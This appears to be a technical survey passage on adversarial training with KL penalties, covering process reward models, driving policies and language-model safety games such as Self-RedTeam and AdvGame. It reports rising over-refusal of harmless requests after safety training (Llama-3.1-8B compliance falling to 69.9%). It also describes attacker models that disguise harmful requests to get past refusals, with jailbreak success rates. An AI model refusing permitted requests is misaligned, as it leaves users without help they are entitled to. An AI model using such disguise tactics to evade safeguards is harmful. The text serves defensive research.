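KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π₀(a))

summed over all possible outputs a. It is zero if the distributions are the same, and it grows as the adversary puts more weight on outputs that the reference model rarely produces. An adversary that always writes a text to which the reference model gives probability p has a divergence of ln(1/p). This is 0.7 for a probability of one half and 6.9 for one in a thousand.

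If V(a) is the adversary's gain from output a and τ is the price on the KL divergence, the best response is

π(a) proportional to π₀(a) × exp(V(a)/τ)

Suppose a fraction p = 1% of the reference model's outputs cause an error, and an error gives the adversary a payoff of 1. The adversary's best response causes an error 99.6% of the time at τ = 0.1, but only 2.7% of the time at τ = 1. The rate crosses 50% near τ = 1/ln(100), or about 0.22, so ln(1/p) plays much the same role as the distance d to the decision boundary did under an L2 cost.

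Budgets and penalties also correspond more closely here than with the L2 cost. The adversary's average gain is linear in its probabilities and the KL divergence is convex, so against a fixed learner every KL budget has a matching penalty weight. That weight still changes as the learner improves.

A KL penalty measures how unusual a text is for the reference model, but it doesn't measure whether the text still means the same thing. A fluent rewrite can turn a harmful request into a harmless one with almost no penalty. The methods for text described below therefore add a separate check on content.

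The penalty can also apply to the weighting of training examples instead of the perturbation. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) keeps the hard limit on embedding perturbations and adds a second adversary that reweights the training examples, subject to both a KL limit and a KL penalty. If two examples have losses of 1 and 3, the harder one gets 7.4 times the weight of the other when the total penalty coefficient is 1, and 1.2 times when it is 10. Adding reweighting to one embedding-based training method cut the average attack success rate on Mistral-7B from 44.1% to 20.6%. Adding it to another method cut the rate on Llama-3-8B from 6.3% to zero, but the model's score on simple harmless questions fell to 65%. Each attack used only 40 harmful requests, so a single request changes an attack's success rate by 2.5 points.

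### A game between making errors and finding them

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, put a KL price on both players. A process reward model checks each step of a written solution, for example to a maths problem. Here it is the learner. The adversary is a language model that takes a correct step and rewrites it to contain an error, and the rewards are:

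| Rewritten step | Learner's verdict | Adversary | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Incorrect | 0 | +1 |
| Still correct | Correct | −1 | +1 |
| Still correct | Incorrect | −1 | −1 |

The rewards do not cancel, so the game is general-sum. Each player maximises

expected reward − τ KL(π‖π₀) + c × entropy of π

Entropy measures how unpredictable a player is, so the last term discourages the adversary from repeating one kind of error. The rewrite also has hard limits. It must be between half and twice as long as the original step, stay within a set edit distance, and be similar in meaning without being a near copy. An automatic checker then tests whether the rewritten step is wrong.

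The KL and entropy terms make each player's payoff strongly concave in its own probabilities, much as a large enough squared-norm penalty did for a smooth loss. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the whole game is strongly monotone. To define this, let F(z) list the negative gradients of both players' payoffs, each with respect to that player's own strategy, when play is at z. The game is strongly monotone if some μ > 0 satisfies

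(F(z) − F(z′))·(z − z′) ≥ μ‖z − z′‖²

for every two points z and z′. Small gradient steps by both players then bring play closer to a single equilibrium. If F also changes at a bounded rate and the steps are small enough, their theorem says that the squared distance to the equilibrium after t steps is at most Cρᵗ, for some ρ below 1. This is called linear convergence. The theorem is for optimistic gradient steps, a relative of extragradient that reuses the previous gradient instead of taking a trial step.

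The weak point is the step from separate concavity to joint monotonicity, for which the paper cites earlier work. The step holds in a zero-sum game with linear expected payoffs because the players' effects on each other cancel. In a general-sum game, they may not cancel. Suppose one player picks x to maximise 2xy − x²/2 and the other picks y to maximise 2xy − y²/2. Each payoff is strongly concave in that player's own move, but gradient steps from x = y = 0.1 increase both numbers without limit, away from the equilibrium at zero. Tripling the squared penalties would bring both back to zero. So τ and c have to be large enough compared with the rewards, not just positive.

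Even then, the theorem is about probabilities, while training adjusts the weights of two neural networks. Juneja and colleagues acknowledge this gap and state in a footnote that they do not claim to find the Nash equilibrium.

The trained checker seems to help. In tests on maths problems, it guided four language models in choosing among up to five candidates for each step. Juneja and colleagues report an average gain of 3.4 points over ReST-MCTS, the best earlier checker they tested, but a simple average of the scores in their table gives a gain of 2.3 points. The largest gain in the table is 5.2 points, on OlympiadBench, although they name JEEBench in the text. On MATH500, the benchmark closest to the training data, the new checker was slightly worse on average.

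Removing the optimiser's optimistic steps lowered one solver's average accuracy on three benchmarks from 85.2% to 79.2%, and removing the entropy bonus lowered it to 80.9%. The adversary's errors became subtler over time. On a problem about dice, it first miscounted the odd faces and later took a simple average of two probabilities that needed different weights.

### A driving game with realistic traffic

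*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) uses a KL limit where the reference is ordinary traffic. The learner is a driving policy that earns reward for making progress and loses it for collisions or leaving the road. The adversary controls other vehicles, and its payoff is the negative of the driver's total reward J, so the underlying game is zero-sum. The paper starts with a KL budget around natural traffic, then turns it into a price:

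maximise average of (−J) − τ KL(adversary's traffic‖reference traffic)

Suppose natural traffic cuts in dangerously 1% of the time, and the driver gets a reward of 4 when it does and 10 otherwise. The adversary's best response makes the dangerous cut-in 17% of the time at τ = 2 and 1.8% of the time at τ = 10. The driver therefore trains on more dangerous cut-ins without facing traffic that never occurs naturally.

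This objective applies a KL penalty only to the adversary, whereas Juneja and colleagues penalise both players. The driving adversary's objective also covers the driver's whole reward, so it can try to force the car off the road as well as into collisions. To save computation, it estimates J from the driver's recent paths instead of simulating every candidate. It is then trained on pairs of traffic patterns to prefer the one that leaves the driver with less reward. The paper reports that this exposes varied failures and improves driving in unseen dangerous situations, but its theory, too, describes an idealised version of the game.

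### Training language models against an attacking model

Safety training can follow the same pattern. In Liu and colleagues' Self-RedTeam, one language model plays both sides. As the adversary, it rewrites a harmful or harmless request. As the learner, it responds to the rewrite without seeing the adversary's reasoning. A judge model then gives the learner points for avoiding harmful content, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and gives the adversary the opposite score. Including harmless requests stops the learner from winning by refusing everything.

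The adversary also receives a bonus if its rewrite matches the original in being harmful or harmless, and an equal penalty if it doesn't. Both roles receive a KL penalty for each token that departs from the reference model. With these terms, the training game is no longer exactly zero-sum.

Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium of the plain zero-sum game, the learner responds to every prompt in a way the judge considers safe. The learner can always refuse, which they assume scores zero, so its equilibrium payoff is at least zero. If any prompt gave it less than zero, the adversary would switch to that prompt. With a KL penalty this no longer follows, because the added penalty may exceed what the adversary gains by switching.

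On Qwen2.5-14B, disguised harmful requests from the WildJailbreak benchmark succeeded 74.2% of the time before training and 37.2% after self-play. Training the learner on a fixed set of attacks lowered the rate only to 50.5%. Self-play also made the adversary's attacks more varied. The adversary used the same tactic in 86.3% of its attacks against a fixed learner, but no tactic exceeded 30% in self-play. Attacks spread over several turns of conversation still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%.

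Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, object to the zero-sum payoff because it lets the adversary win by making the learner produce gibberish. In their game, AdvGame, the adversary is rewarded when the learner gives a useful answer to a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. The learner is rewarded for the reverse, and neither is rewarded for gibberish. The players are separate models, each with a penalty of 0.1 times its KL divergence from its own reference model. The adversary receives an infinite penalty for a rewrite that changes the meaning of the request, which makes faithfulness a hard limit.

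They argue that this game has a unique equilibrium if each player can choose its probabilities separately for every input. But they treat the learner as if it knew the original request behind each rewrite. If the same wording could come from a harmful or a harmless request, the learner's best response would depend on how often the adversary used it for each, as in the game with two thresholds.

The table shows how often attacks succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B. The HarmBench attacks were fixed in advance, and the others adapted to each model. TAP, like PAIR, produces readable prompts.

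| Training | HarmBench | PAIR | TAP | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 37.2% | 40.3% | 23.4% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% |

AdvGame does far better against readable attacks but has no advantage against GCG. That fits the KL penalty, which keeps the adversary close to ordinary language, so the learner rarely trains against anything else. Paulus and colleagues say they deliberately left out unreadable attacks. The training also made the models more cautious, with compliance on harmless WildJailbreak requests falling from 100% to 94.4% for Qwen and from 98.8% to 69.9% for Llama-3.1-8B.

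Paulus and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time, again measuring attack success on Qwen:

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Adversary not trained to attack | 5.1% | 16.6% |
| Judge scores responses one at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% |
| No averaging of past weights | 19.9% | 49.5% |

An adversary that kept learning helped, especially on WildJailbreak. But having the judge compare responses in pairs, and generating training text with a running average of each player's past weights, made a bigger difference on both benchmarks. Most of AdvGame's lead over Self-RedTeam may therefore come from how it trains the players, and less from its choice of payoffs.
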